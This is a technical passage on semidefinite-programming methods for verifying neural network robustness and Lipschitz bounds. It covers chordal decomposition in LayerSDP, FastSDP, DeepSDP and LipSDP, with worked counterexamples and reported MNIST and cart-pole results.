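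We can treat the constant and each layer as groups of rows, and join two groups whenever some block contains both. The layers then form a chain, and the constant is adjacent to every layer. Batten and colleagues describe only the chain and leave the constant implicit, but the graph is still chordal with the constant included. The chain has no cycles, so every cycle passes through the constant, and any cycle of four or more groups has a chord from the constant to a layer that isn't next to it on the cycle. The maximal cliques are {1, xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁}, one for each block.

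These cliques form a clique tree in which each clique connects to the next, and neighbours share exactly the groups 1 and xᵢ₊₁. The overlap constraints require neighbouring blocks to have the same value in every entry for those groups, so all four conditions hold and the two optimal values are equal.

The running example with one neuron per layer shows the completion in numbers. Let x₀ lie between −1 and 1, and let x₁ = max(x₀, 0) and x₂ = max(2x₁ − 1, 0). The matrix below combines two feasible blocks, and the question mark is the entry that neither block contains:

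| | 1 | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| x₀ | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | ? |
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | ? | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The earlier formula for the missing entry gives

P[x₀x₂] = 0 × 0.2 + (0.32 − 0 × 0.4)(0.24 − 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.32 − 0.4²) = 0.32.

With this value the 4 by 4 matrix is positive semidefinite. Any value from about 0.15 to 0.49 would also work, but 0 would not, so padding a solver's blocks with zeros doesn't give a valid P.

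For wider layers, let Cᵢⱼ = P[xᵢxⱼᵀ] − P[xᵢ]P[xⱼ]ᵀ, which is the covariance of layers i and j. A valid choice is then

P[x₀x₂ᵀ] = P[x₀]P[x₂]ᵀ + C₀₁C₁₁⁺C₁₂,

where C₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C₁₁, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. This choice assumes that layers 0 and 2 are correlated only through layer 1. In a deeper network, we can merge the first two blocks in this way, then merge the result with the third block, and so on.

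### Triangle cuts and inactive neurons

Since the split leaves the optimal value unchanged, it can't make the bound tighter. LayerSDP is tighter than the original relaxation because of its linear constraints, called cuts. If the pre-activation of a layer lies between l̂ and û, the cut is

Pᵢ[xᵢ₊₁] ≤ k ⊙ (WᵢPᵢ[xᵢ] + bᵢ − l̂) + max(l̂, 0),  k = (max(û, 0) − max(l̂, 0)) / (û − l̂),

with the division done entry by entry. For a neuron that can be on or off, this is the upper line of the triangle.

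The cut uses only first moments of adjacent layers, so it adds no edges to the sparsity graph and the split remains lossless. Proposition 3 rules out chordal decomposition as the source of the tighter bound, although the paper's abstract links the two. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio confirm in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* that LayerSDP without the cuts is equivalent to the original relaxation.

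The third change concerns neurons that are stable, meaning that they stay on one side of zero for every permitted input. If û ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and always outputs 0. The original SDP isn't exact even for such a neuron, while the cut forces its mean to be 0. Batten and colleagues then delete the neuron's row and column from the matrix, which leaves the optimal value unchanged. (To preserve the value exactly, the program should still require the mean pre-activation to be at most 0, which it can do without the deleted row.)

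If l̂ ≥ 0, the neuron is strictly active and its output equals its pre-activation. LayerSDP keeps the neuron's row. *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio) notes that a single linear equation can replace a strictly active neuron's ReLU constraints.

How much pruning helps depends on the image and the radius. Many neurons are usually stable at a small radius, but the number falls as the radius grows. As Batten and colleagues acknowledge, one could also prune without the split by deleting the inactive neurons first and applying the original SDP to the smaller network, although earlier work hadn't done so.

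### FastSDP keeps only the first moments

The number of overlap equations grows with the square of the layer width, so Batten and colleagues also tried FastSDP, a version that needs less computation. It requires the first moments of the shared layer to match in neighbouring blocks but drops the equations for the second moments. A layer of 200 neurons then needs 200 overlap equations instead of 20,300.

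FastSDP is still sound, because a real run of the network gives blocks that agree on everything and so satisfy the remaining equations. The minimum therefore can't exceed the true margin. The bound is also at least as good as the triangle LP's, because the first moments agree between blocks and satisfy the triangle constraints, so they form a feasible solution of the LP with the same objective value. But two blocks may now have different second moments for pairs of neurons in their shared layer, so the completion theorem no longer applies.

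A small network shows what can go wrong. It has one input a between −1 and 1, a first hidden layer with p = max(a, 0) and q = max(−a, 0), and a second hidden layer with r = max(p + q − 1, 0). Since p + q = |a| ≤ 1, r is always 0. If the margin is 0.3 − r, its true minimum is 0.3, so the network is robust.

In FastSDP, the first block can be the average of two real runs of the first layer, with (a, p, q) equal to (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1). The second block can be the average of (p, q, r) = (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). Both points in the second block satisfy the equation for r, although p and q are never both 1 in the real network. The means of p and q are 0.5 in both blocks, so the two blocks are feasible together in FastSDP. The mean of r is 0.5, which makes the margin −0.2, so verification fails. The triangle LP gives the same bound.

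LayerSDP has five overlap equations here. The pair satisfies four of them, including those for P[p²] and P[q²], but violates the one for P[pq], which is 0 in the first block and 0.5 in the second. The pair is therefore infeasible for LayerSDP.

We can work out the LayerSDP bound with the vector picture from earlier, in which each value becomes a vector and its mean is the component along the unit vector e. Let S = |p|² + |q|², and let M be the sum of the means of p and q. Adding the two ReLU equations gives S = a·(p − q). This is at most |p − q|, because |a| ≤ 1. By the parallelogram law,

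|p + q|² = 2S − |p − q|² ≤ 2S − S².

The bounds on p and q give S ≤ M, and the triangle cuts give M ≤ 1, so |p + q|² ≤ 2M − M². The pre-activation of r is the vector p + q − e, whose squared length is therefore at most 1 − M². The sphere argument then limits the mean of r to

½(M − 1 + √(1 − M²)).

This is largest at M = 1/√2, where it equals (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207, and some choice of vectors attains this value. LayerSDP therefore returns a margin of about 0.093 and proves robustness, which it could not do without the equation for P[pq].

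### Results on MNIST

Batten and colleagues tested eight fully connected ReLU networks on the first 100 images of the MNIST test set, leaving out any the network misclassified. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and varied the radius from 0.01 to 0.05. Three came from Raghunathan and colleagues: MLP-Adv, which has three hidden layers and was trained against attacks, and MLP-LP and MLP-SDP, which have one hidden layer each. The other four were deeper networks from earlier work on linear relaxations. Their names give the number of layers and the neurons per layer, as in 6×100.

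Symbolic interval arithmetic supplied the preliminary bounds. MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, solved the programs on a desktop with an Intel i9-10850K processor and 32 GB of memory. The table gives verified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves robust. As before, a gradient-based attack gives an upper bound on the verified accuracy of any sound method.

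| Network | Radius | Upper limit from attack | LayerSDP | FastSDP | Original SDP | Triangle LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 72% | 82% | 65% |
| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | same as LayerSDP | 80% | 79% |
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 84% | 84% | same as LayerSDP | 80% | 35% |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91% | 75% | 24% | no figure | 21% |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86% | 35% | 18% | no figure | 18% |
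| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 33% | no figure | 30% |
| 9×200 | 0.015 | 91% | 42% | 27% | no figure | 27% |

The figures for the original SDP come from Raghunathan and colleagues, who used more images and cruder preliminary bounds, so small differences from LayerSDP mean little. LayerSDP and FastSDP are identical for networks with one hidden layer, because there is only one block and no overlap.

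On the four deep networks, FastSDP verifies at most three percentage points more than the triangle LP, and on the two nine-layer networks it verifies the same share as the LP. Nearly all of the semidefinite relaxation's advantage on these networks depends on the second-moment equations that FastSDP drops. On MLP-Adv, FastSDP verifies a smaller share than the published result for the original SDP. FastSDP is sound, but its bound has no guarantee relative to the original SDP's.

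LayerSDP does much better with six layers than with nine. On the six-layer networks, it verifies 75% and 92%, while the better of kPoly and OptC2V verifies 44.1% and 60.1%. These two methods are stronger linear relaxations that treat several neurons or several inputs together. On the nine-layer networks, LayerSDP verifies less than the better of the two, with 35% against 38.4% on 9×100 and 42% against 52.8% on 9×200. The linear methods' figures also come from earlier papers.

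LayerSDP falls about 50 percentage points short of the attack's limit on both nine-layer networks. Some of the images in this gap may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. The rest are unverified because the relaxation is loose or because the solver failed, and Ueda and colleagues found solver failures to be a problem in deep networks. Splitting doesn't loosen the relaxation, because the undivided program with the same cuts has the same optimal value.

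### Where the speed-up comes from

The table below gives the solving times for the same networks, in seconds per image. To save time, Batten and colleagues ran the original SDP on only three images per network and averaged the results. The last column is the original SDP's time divided by LayerSDP's.

| Network | Original SDP | LayerSDP | FastSDP | Speed-up of LayerSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 3,974 | 159.8 | 81.1 | 25 |
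| MLP-LP | 2,453 | 12.1 | same as LayerSDP | 203 |
| MLP-SDP | 17,726 | 3,392 | same as LayerSDP | 5.2 |
| 6×100 | 2,456 | 545.3 | 31.3 | 4.5 |
| 9×100 | 2,386 | 470.3 | 38.8 | 5.1 |
| 6×200 | 16,030 | 2,133 | 89.2 | 7.5 |
| 9×200 | 19,698 | 1,874 | 130.8 | 10.5 |

Averages over three images are rough. For example, the original SDP appears slightly faster on 9×100 than on 6×100, although the 9×100 network has a larger matrix. The differences between rows are still large enough to test the explanations for the speed-up.

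The biggest gain is on MLP-LP, where the time fell from 2,453 to 12.1 seconds. This network has only one hidden layer, so splitting between layers has no effect on it. MLP-SDP also has a single block but gained only a factor of 5.2. Something other than the layer split must explain both gains and the large difference between them. Pruning could be the reason if far more neurons were inactive in MLP-LP than in MLP-SDP, but the paper doesn't report how many were inactive.

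The two published explanations for LayerSDP's speedup on the 64-neuron network differ. Batten and colleagues report that LayerSDP was two orders of magnitude faster than the original SDP, and credit the combination of pruning and layer decomposition. Zheng and colleagues reproduce this result in their survey but attribute it to sparsity alone, although Zheng co-wrote both papers.

A rough count suggests that neither explanation is complete. According to Zheng and colleagues, the computation for one interior-point step grows like n³m + n²m² + m³, where n is the side of the matrix and m is the number of equality constraints. The original program for this network has n = 913 and, counting each inequality as an equation with a slack variable, m = 1,233. Pruning can remove at most the 128 hidden neurons, which leaves the 784 pixels and the constant, so n and m are both still at least 785. Each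 term therefore falls by a factor of less than four. The layer split doesn't improve on this limit, because its first block still contains all the pixels and the split adds overlap equations. Pruning and the layer split as written therefore can't make a single step a hundred times faster.

The software may explain the rest. Batten and colleagues split the relaxation with a routine from SparseCoLO, a package that converts sparse SDPs into smaller ones and balances block size against the number of overlap equations. No constraint multiplies two different pixels, so the routine could divide the first block much further. Each inactive neuron would then shrink many small blocks at once, which would also fit the large gain on MLP-LP. This is speculative, because the paper doesn't report the sizes of the blocks MOSEK received.

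They also replaced YALMIP, the modelling toolbox used to implement the original SDP, with their own conversion into the solver's standard form. They had found that YALMIP was slow and ignored the layer structure. The table counts only the time MOSEK reports, not the time spent building the programs. But the two conversions may have given MOSEK programs with different structure, which could also affect the solving time.

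The four deep networks give better evidence of what the layer split contributes, because they have the most layers to separate. LayerSDP was 4.5 to 10.5 times faster on them, and the gain was larger with nine layers than with six at both widths, as one would expect from the split. Some of that gain comes from pruning, and some may come from the conversion. The paper doesn't test the undivided program with the same cuts, pruning and conversion on the same images, which would be necessary to separate these effects.

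Even with the speed-up, LayerSDP took about half an hour per image on each of the networks with 200 neurons per layer. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still described SDP verifiers as limited to small models because of their cubic complexity.

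## Splitting the matrix inequality of DeepSDP

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas introduced DeepSDP in 2019. It starts from a linear matrix inequality instead of LayerSDP's lifted matrix, so splitting it relies on the decomposition theorem rather than the completion theorem. DeepSDP also allows properties that relate the network's output to its input, and these can make the sparsity graph harder to split.

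### A proof as a weighted sum

DeepSDP proves a property by adding up inequalities that every run of the network satisfies. Let v = (1, x₀, …, x_L) again contain the constant 1, the input and the values of all L hidden layers. The network's output is y = W_L x_L + b_L. DeepSDP uses quadratic expressions in v to describe the input set, the activation functions and the property to prove.

To describe the input set, DeepSDP can use the bound (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0 on each input coordinate. Multiplying each bound by some τ ≥ 0 and adding the results gives vᵀZ_in v ≥ 0, where the matrix Z_in depends linearly on the multipliers τ.

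For the activations, DeepSDP uses limits on the slope. The slope of ReLU between any two points is at least 0 and at most 1, and the same holds for the sigmoid and tanh functions. More generally, if the slope lies between a and b and the function passes through the origin, its output x at pre-activation z satisfies

(x − az)(bz − x) ≥ 0.

Each neuron's inequality gets its own multiplier 2λ, with λ ≥ 0. Further terms linear in x and z can express other facts, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z for ReLU. Summing over all neurons gives vᵀZ_ac v ≥ 0.

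The property to prove is also a quadratic inequality, vᵀZ_out v ≤ 0. It may limit the output alone, as in cᵀy ≤ d, or relate the output to the input. For example, the L₂-gain bound ‖y‖ ≤ κ‖x₀‖ becomes ‖y‖² − κ²‖x₀‖² ≤ 0.

DeepSDP then searches for multipliers that satisfy

Z = Z_in + Z_ac + Z_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means negative semidefinite. If it finds them, then vᵀZv ≤ 0 for every v. On a real run, the contributions of Z_in and Z_ac are nonnegative, so the contribution of Z_out can't be positive, and the property holds. If no such multipliers exist, the property may still be true, as with the other relaxations.

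A chain of two ReLU neurons shows what such a proof looks like. Let x₀ lie between −1 and 1, let x₁ = max(x₀, 0) and x₂ = max(x₁, 0), and suppose we want to prove that x₂ ≤ 1. Setting τ = λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 gives

(1 − x₀²) + 2x₁(x₀ − x₁) + 2x₂(x₁ − x₂) + 2(x₂ − 1) = −(x₀ − x₁)² − (x₁ − x₂)² − (x₂ − 1)².

The right-hand side is never positive. The first three terms on the left are never negative on a real run, so 2(x₂ − 1) can't be positive. The matrix Z in this proof is

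| | 1 | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₀ | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

We can also search for the best bound instead of testing a given one. In this example, we replace the 1 in x₂ ≤ 1 with a variable and minimise it. For the L₂ gain, we minimise κ², which appears linearly in Z_out.

### Adding blocks instead of completing a matrix

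*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* describes DeepSDP as the dual of a semidefinite relaxation of a quadratic program. The multipliers in Z are the dual variables of the constraints on a lifted matrix, and Z is zero at that matrix's unused entries.

We can split the example by inspection. The term −(x₀ − x₁)² involves only x₀ and x₁, so we can put it in a block on {1, x₀, x₁}. The other two terms fit in a block on {1, x₁, x₂}. Both blocks are negative semidefinite, and adding them gives Z. The entry for x₁² in Z is −2, and each block contributes −1 to it.

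In a real verification problem, a solver has to find this division of the shared entries together with the multipliers. The large LMI is replaced by a set of smaller ones and an equation that requires the blocks to add up to Z. Blocks that satisfy these constraints are enough to prove the large LMI, because a sum of negative semidefinite matrices is always negative semidefinite. A poor choice of blocks therefore can't produce a false proof, although it may cause the solver to miss a valid one.

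### From output limits to general specifications

DeepSDP didn't use this sparsity. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021) split its linear matrix inequality using the fact that each layer depends only on the one before. They described the sparsity pattern as a block arrow, meaning overlapping blocks along the diagonal plus a full row and column for the constant. They report in their abstract a significant speed-up with no loss of accuracy.

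Xue and colleagues say this earlier method covers a restricted version of DeepSDP for ReLU networks. It doesn't allow arbitrary quadratic relations between input and output, and it considers only constraints that come from slope limits. They also say that Newton and Papachristodoulou only conjectured the chordal sparsity, although Newton and Papachristodoulou claim in their 2021 abstract to show it. Xue and colleagues prove the sparsity pattern and remove the restriction on input-output relations.

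### Why an input–output property closes a cycle

We can find the pattern by checking which products each part of Z contains. The input constraints use only the constant and x₀. The pre-activation of a neuron in layer k + 1 is a weighted sum of xₖ plus a bias, so that neuron's constraint uses only the constant, xₖ and the neuron itself. This relies on each neuron having a separate multiplier. (The original DeepSDP also allowed multipliers that couple different neurons, but these turned out to be invalid for slope limits.)

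The input and activation constraints therefore give the same chordal graph as LayerSDP. This graph is a chain of layers in which every layer is also connected to the constant 1, so its maximal cliques are {1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁}.

If the property multiplies inputs by outputs, the entries between x₀ and x_L become nonzero, because y depends on x_L. This turns the chain into a cycle, x₀–x₁–…–x_L–x₀. With three or more hidden layers, the cycle contains at least four layers, including the input, and has no chord, so the graph is no longer chordal and the decomposition theorem doesn't apply directly.

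A property that involves both input and output closes the cycle only if it contains a product of the two. Xue and colleagues give the L₂ gain as an example of what the earlier restriction excluded, but ‖y‖² − κ²‖x₀‖² contains no such product, so the graph remains a chain with the constant attached. A limit on how far the output can be from the input, ‖y − x₀‖ ≤ r, does close the cycle, because squaring the norm gives the term −2x₀ᵀy. Such a limit would be natural for a network that predicts the next state of a physical system from its current state.

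### The blocks of Chordal-DeepSDP

Xue and colleagues restore chordality by treating the last hidden layer as if it were adjacent to every other layer. This divides the cycle into triangles that all share x_L. The maximal cliques are

{1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁, x_L} for k = 0, …, L − 2,

so each block contains two adjacent layers, the last hidden layer and the constant. There are L − 1 of them, or K − 2 in the paper's notation, where K = L + 1 counts the input as a layer. The resulting program, Chordal-DeepSDP, replaces Z ⪯ 0 with one negative semidefinite block per clique and the equation that makes them add up to Z.

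By the equivalence theorem, a choice of multipliers solves DeepSDP exactly when those multipliers, together with some blocks, solve Chordal-DeepSDP. This follows from the decomposition theorem because Z is zero outside the larger chordal graph. The equivalence holds for any quadratic property of the input and output.

The equivalence still holds when many other constraints are added. Any valid quadratic inequality that involves only the constant and two adjacent layers uses entries that some block already contains, so it adds no edge to the graph. Such inequalities include the triangle cuts of LayerSDP and interval bounds on the neurons. Xue and colleagues used the LiRPA library to compute interval bounds, and found that such extra constraints helped describe the activations more tightly.

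The saving grows with the depth of the network. For a network with two inputs and 50 hidden layers of 20 neurons, the matrix Z has side 2 + 1,000 + 1 = 1,003, while the largest blocks of Chordal-DeepSDP have side 20 + 20 + 20 + 1 = 61. Doubling the number of hidden layers would roughly double the side of Z and the number of blocks, but the largest blocks would still have side 61.

All blocks can share the input instead of the last layer. Joining the input to every layer also divides the cycle into triangles and gives an equally valid split, with cliques {1, x₀, xₖ, xₖ₊₁}. In the example, the largest block then has side 43, because the input has only two coordinates. For an image classifier, sharing the last hidden layer is usually better because the input is so large.

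If the property has no product of inputs and outputs, neither extension is necessary. The cliques {1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁} are enough, and the largest block in the example is 41 × 41. On the small MNIST network with two hidden layers, Chordal-DeepSDP has only one clique, so it doesn't split the matrix, while the chain gives the same two blocks as LayerSDP.

### Splitting the blocks a second time

Most blocks of Chordal-DeepSDP contain x_L only because of the added edges. In the blocks for k = 1, …, L − 3, the entries of Z that pair x_L with xₖ or xₖ₊₁ are zero. Xue and colleagues therefore split each of these middle blocks into one block on {1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁} and another on {1, x_L}, and call the result Chordal-DeepSDP-2. In the 50-layer example, a middle block of side 61 becomes two blocks with sides 41 and 21.

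The first and last blocks have to stay whole, so the paper's definition makes an exception for them. The first contains the products of x₀ and x_L from the property, and the last contains the products of x_{L−1} and x_L from the activation constraints. Dividing the last block the same way as the others would leave no place for the connection between the last two hidden layers.

If the property has no product of inputs and outputs, we can prove that this further division loses nothing. The graph of Z is then the chain with the constant attached, and the decomposition theorem gives one block for each clique {1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁}. Each clique lies inside a block of Chordal-DeepSDP-2. The first pair of layers is in the first block, the last two pairs are in the last block, and every other pair has its own block. So whenever DeepSDP finds a proof, Chordal-DeepSDP-2 can find one with the same multipliers.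 This result covers the L₂ gain and any half-space or ellipsoid that constrains only the output.

With such a product, the equivalence is harder to justify. One version of the paper derives it from the decomposition theorem, arguing that each middle block must have zeros between x_L and its other layers. But Z is the sum of the blocks, so an entry of Z can also be zero because nonzero entries in the blocks cancel, such as a positive entry in one block and a negative one in its neighbour. The final version only conjectures that the programs are equivalent.

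### A property that the second split cannot prove

Such cancellation is sometimes unavoidable. Take a network with four hidden layers and one neuron per layer, and let g = 2cos 36° ≈ 1.618. Suppose that −Z, which must be positive semidefinite, is the matrix below, with zeros in the row and column for the constant.

| | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1.618 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
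| x₁ | −1 | 1.618 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | −1 | 1.618 | −1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.618 | −1 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.618 |

This is the five-vertex case of Vandenberghe and Andersen's cycle construction. The corresponding quadratic expression is a sum of three squares:

(1/g)(gx₀ − x₁ + x₄)² + (x₁ − x₂ + x₄/g)² + g(x₃ − (x₂ + x₄)/g)².

Each square fits in one block of Chordal-DeepSDP. The middle square contains the products x₁x₄ and x₂x₄, but the other two squares cancel them, so the matrix has zeros in both places. No other choice of blocks works for this matrix, apart from adding and subtracting terms in the constant, which don't affect these entries. Chordal-DeepSDP-2 allows neither product in its middle blocks, so it can't represent this matrix.

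This alone doesn't disprove the conjecture, because the solver also chooses the multipliers, and a different choice might give a matrix that does split. We can test that possibility with a small network. Let each hidden neuron be

xₖ₊₁ = tanh(wxₖ), with w = 2/g ≈ 1.236,

and let the output be y = x₄. The input lies between −1 and 1. The property to prove is

gx₀² + 2x₀y ≥ 0,

which is true because x₀ and y always have the same sign. DeepSDP can prove it. With λ = g/2 for every neuron and no weight on the input constraint, −Z is exactly the matrix above. Chordal-DeepSDP therefore proves it too.

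To see that Chordal-DeepSDP-2 can't, consider the run that starts from x₀ = 0.5. Rounded to two decimals, the hidden values are 0.55, 0.59, 0.62 and 0.65. Since tanh is an odd function, the run from −0.5 gives the same values with the opposite signs. Now build one lifted block for each block of the split by averaging over these two runs:

- The block on {1, x₀, x₁, x₄} uses the real values of x₀ and x₁, but reverses the sign of x₄.
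- The block on {1, x₁, x₂} uses the real values.
- The block on {1, x₂, x₃, x₄} also uses the real values.

All means are zero, and the squares don't depend on the signs, so the blocks agree wherever they overlap. The block on {1, x₄} contains only a zero mean and a square that the other blocks already have. Every pair of adjacent layers has values from real runs, so these blocks satisfy the input constraint and every activation constraint. But the first block gives

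gx₀² + 2x₀y ≈ 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.24,

which violates the property.

No choice of multipliers makes Z a sum of negative semidefinite blocks. If one did, the inner product of Z with the lifted blocks would be at most zero. But the input and activation constraints contribute a nonnegative amount to it, and the violated property contributes about 0.24, so it is positive. The two programs are therefore not equivalent for some properties that DeepSDP allows, and the conjecture does not hold for all of them.

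Adding constraints between adjacent layers wouldn't help, because the adjacent values in the blocks come from real runs and satisfy any valid constraint. The missing information is how x₁, x₂ and x₄ relate to one another. The first block gives x₄ the opposite sign from x₁, the second gives x₁ and x₂ the same sign, and the last gives x₂ and x₄ the same sign. These relations contradict each other, and the block on {1, x₁, x₂, x₄} in Chordal-DeepSDP would detect that. Dividing that block is the same mistake as leaving out the central clique in the earlier six-vertex example.

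The loss can be substantial. If we replace g by a variable coefficient c, the property becomes cx₀² + 2x₀y ≥ 0. DeepSDP proves it for c = 1.618. Starting the construction from inputs closer and closer to zero shows that Chordal-DeepSDP-2 can prove it only if c is at least 2w⁴, or about 4.67. This is one artificial network, and the loss on trained networks could be much smaller. Users can avoid the problem by using Chordal-DeepSDP for properties with input–output products.

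Using general-purpose software is another way to avoid leaving out a block. The *Chordal decomposition* tutorial for JuMP, a modelling package for the Julia programming language, describes an add-on that splits large sparse semidefinite constraints after a one-line change to the program. Users don't have to work out the cliques by hand, although a general routine may choose different blocks from the layer-based ones.

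### Tests on cart-pole and random networks

Xue and colleagues tested the programs on networks that had learned the dynamics of a cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a moving cart balances a pole. They report that both decompositions scaled significantly better than DeepSDP and lost no accuracy. The equivalence theorem guarantees that Chordal-DeepSDP loses no accuracy. The chain argument shows the same for Chordal-DeepSDP-2 when the property has no input–output products, so tests of such properties can't reveal the loss of accuracy in the tanh example.

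Another version of the paper describes tests on random ReLU networks in more detail. The networks have two inputs, two outputs and either 10 or 20 neurons per hidden layer, and the deepest have dozens of hidden layers. Both inputs range from 0.5 to 1.5. Each test looks for a small ellipse that provably contains every output. Xue and colleagues ran 100,000 sampled inputs through each network to fix the ellipse's centre and shape, then minimised its size with the solver MOSEK on machines with 80 processor cores and 692 GB of memory. Their repository, *nn sdp*, contains scripts that repeat the timing and ellipse experiments.

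Chordal-DeepSDP-2 was consistently faster than both DeepSDP and Chordal-DeepSDP, especially on deep networks. Because the ellipse limits only the output, Chordal-DeepSDP-2 lost no accuracy relative to DeepSDP with the same constraints. Its middle blocks are also the ones that the chain would give, which suggests that part of its advantage over Chordal-DeepSDP came from removing edges that were unnecessary for this property.

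The decompositions' speed advantage over DeepSDP depends on a parameter β, which the tests varied from 0 to 7. Larger values let activation constraints connect neurons further apart and enlarge the blocks by up to β rows. DeepSDP slowed down quickly as β increased, while the two decompositions slowed down more gradually. But Xue and colleagues describe DeepSDP as competitive at β = 0, which is the setting that matters most. Larger values need multipliers that couple different neurons, and they note in a footnote that only uncoupled multipliers are valid for slope limits. The tighter ellipses they found at larger β are therefore not reliable evidence of better accuracy, although the times still show how the programs respond to denser matrices.

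DeepSDP's good performance at β = 0 also depended on the form in which they gave it to the solver. They used the dual form, which was often more than ten times faster to solve than the primal. They found no such speedup for the decomposed programs, and suggest that this is because of the large equation requiring the blocks to add up to Z.

Both sets of tests favour splitting, because the random networks are narrow and deep and a cart-pole's state consists of only four numbers. Wide layers produce large blocks however deep the network is. If every hidden layer has n neurons, a typical block has 3n + 1 rows in Chordal-DeepSDP and 2n + 1 in the chain. For n = 200, these are 601 and 401, already at or beyond the few hundred rows that Zheng and colleagues give as the practical limit for most general-purpose solvers. Making these blocks smaller would require sparsity inside the layers, but a fully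 connected weight matrix links every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next.

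## Splitting the matrix inequality for Lipschitz bounds

DeepSDP proves a property for one set of inputs, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits how far the output can move when any input moves a given distance. LipSDP, the semidefinite program that computes such bounds, has a simpler sparsity graph than DeepSDP and splits more cleanly. However, the published split has a parameter that can produce false bounds because of an error in LipSDP.

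### From a Lipschitz bound to robustness

A number κ is a Lipschitz bound for f if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ κ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. The smallest such κ is the Lipschitz constant. Distances here are Euclidean.

Suppose the correct class leads every rival by at least m at some input. Its lead over one rival is the inner product of the scores with a vector whose nonzero entries are 1 and −1. This vector has length √2, so moving the input by a distance ε changes the lead by at most √2κε. The label therefore can't change if κ ≤ m/(√2ε), as Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*.

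For example, with κ = 10 and a lead of 2, this certifies a radius of about 0.14. In the earlier MNIST experiments, every pixel could change by ε, which moves a 784-pixel image a distance of up to 28ε. A radius of 0.14 therefore covers a change of only 0.005 per pixel. However, a single computation works for every image.

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. The simplest upper bound, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms (largest singular values), is usually loose. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) explains that this bound uses only the fact that a ReLU never stretches distances and ignores that the ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1.

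### The LipSDP inequality

LipSDP compares two runs of the same network. Let dₖ be the difference between the two values of xₖ. The biases cancel, so the pre-activations of layer k differ by Wₖ₋₁dₖ₋₁, and the matrix needs no row for the constant 1. If a neuron's pre-activation changes by e and its output by d, the slope limits give d(e − d) ≥ 0.

Let Λₖ be a diagonal matrix of nonnegative multipliers for hidden layer k. LipSDP minimises κ² subject to

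κ²‖d₀‖² − ‖W_L d_L‖² − 2 Σ dₖᵀΛₖ(Wₖ₋₁dₖ₋₁ − dₖ) ≥ 0

for all vectors d₀, …, d_L. On a real pair of runs the sum is nonnegative, so the first two terms must satisfy ‖W_L d_L‖ ≤ κ‖d₀‖, which is the Lipschitz bound. With two hidden layers, the condition says that this matrix is positive semidefinite:

| | d₀ | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₀ | κ²I | −W₀ᵀΛ₁ | 0 |
| d₁ | −Λ₁W₀ | 2Λ₁ | −W₁ᵀΛ₂ |
| d₂ | 0 | −Λ₂W₁ | 2Λ₂ − W₂ᵀW₂ |

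As in DeepSDP, constraints with diagonal multipliers link only adjacent layers, so the matrix is block tridiagonal for a network of any depth. Its nonzero blocks lie only on the diagonal or next to it.

Fazlyab and colleagues call this version LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for each layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of hidden neurons.

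With diagonal multipliers, the bound holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, so it can never be lower than the spectral norm of W_L⋯W₀. For example, the network max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) always returns x and has Lipschitz constant 1, but LipSDP-Neuron gives 2. Fazlyab and colleagues use this spectral norm as a lower bound on the true constant when they judge how tight their results are, but the example shows that it isn't a valid lower bound for ReLU networks in general.

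### Chordal-LipSDP

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies the decomposition theorem to this matrix. With diagonal multipliers, the layers form a chain, as they do for the L₂ gain in DeepSDP. The cliques are {xₖ, xₖ₊₁} for k = 0, …, L − 1, and each block has side nₖ + nₖ₊₁. Like Chordal-DeepSDP, Chordal-LipSDP replaces the large constraint with smaller constraints on these blocks. It has the same optimal value as LipSDP.

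The method also has a sparsity parameter τ, which works like β in the DeepSDP tests. With all the hidden neurons in one list, τ allows extra multipliers for pairs of neurons at most τ places apart. Setting τ = 0 gives LipSDP-Neuron, and the largest possible τ gives LipSDP-Network. The conference version notes that the equivalence theorem assumes the same τ in both programs, so the claim of zero accuracy loss applies to splitting at a fixed τ, not to reducing τ.

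Xue and colleagues tested 50 networks with random weights, two inputs and two outputs. The hidden layers had 10 to 50 neurons, and the depth ranged from 5 to 50 layers, including the output layer. The largest network gives a 2,452 × 2,452 matrix, while its blocks at τ = 0 are at most 100 × 100. They solved the programs with MOSEK for every τ from 0 to 6, on a 28-core machine with 125 GB of memory.

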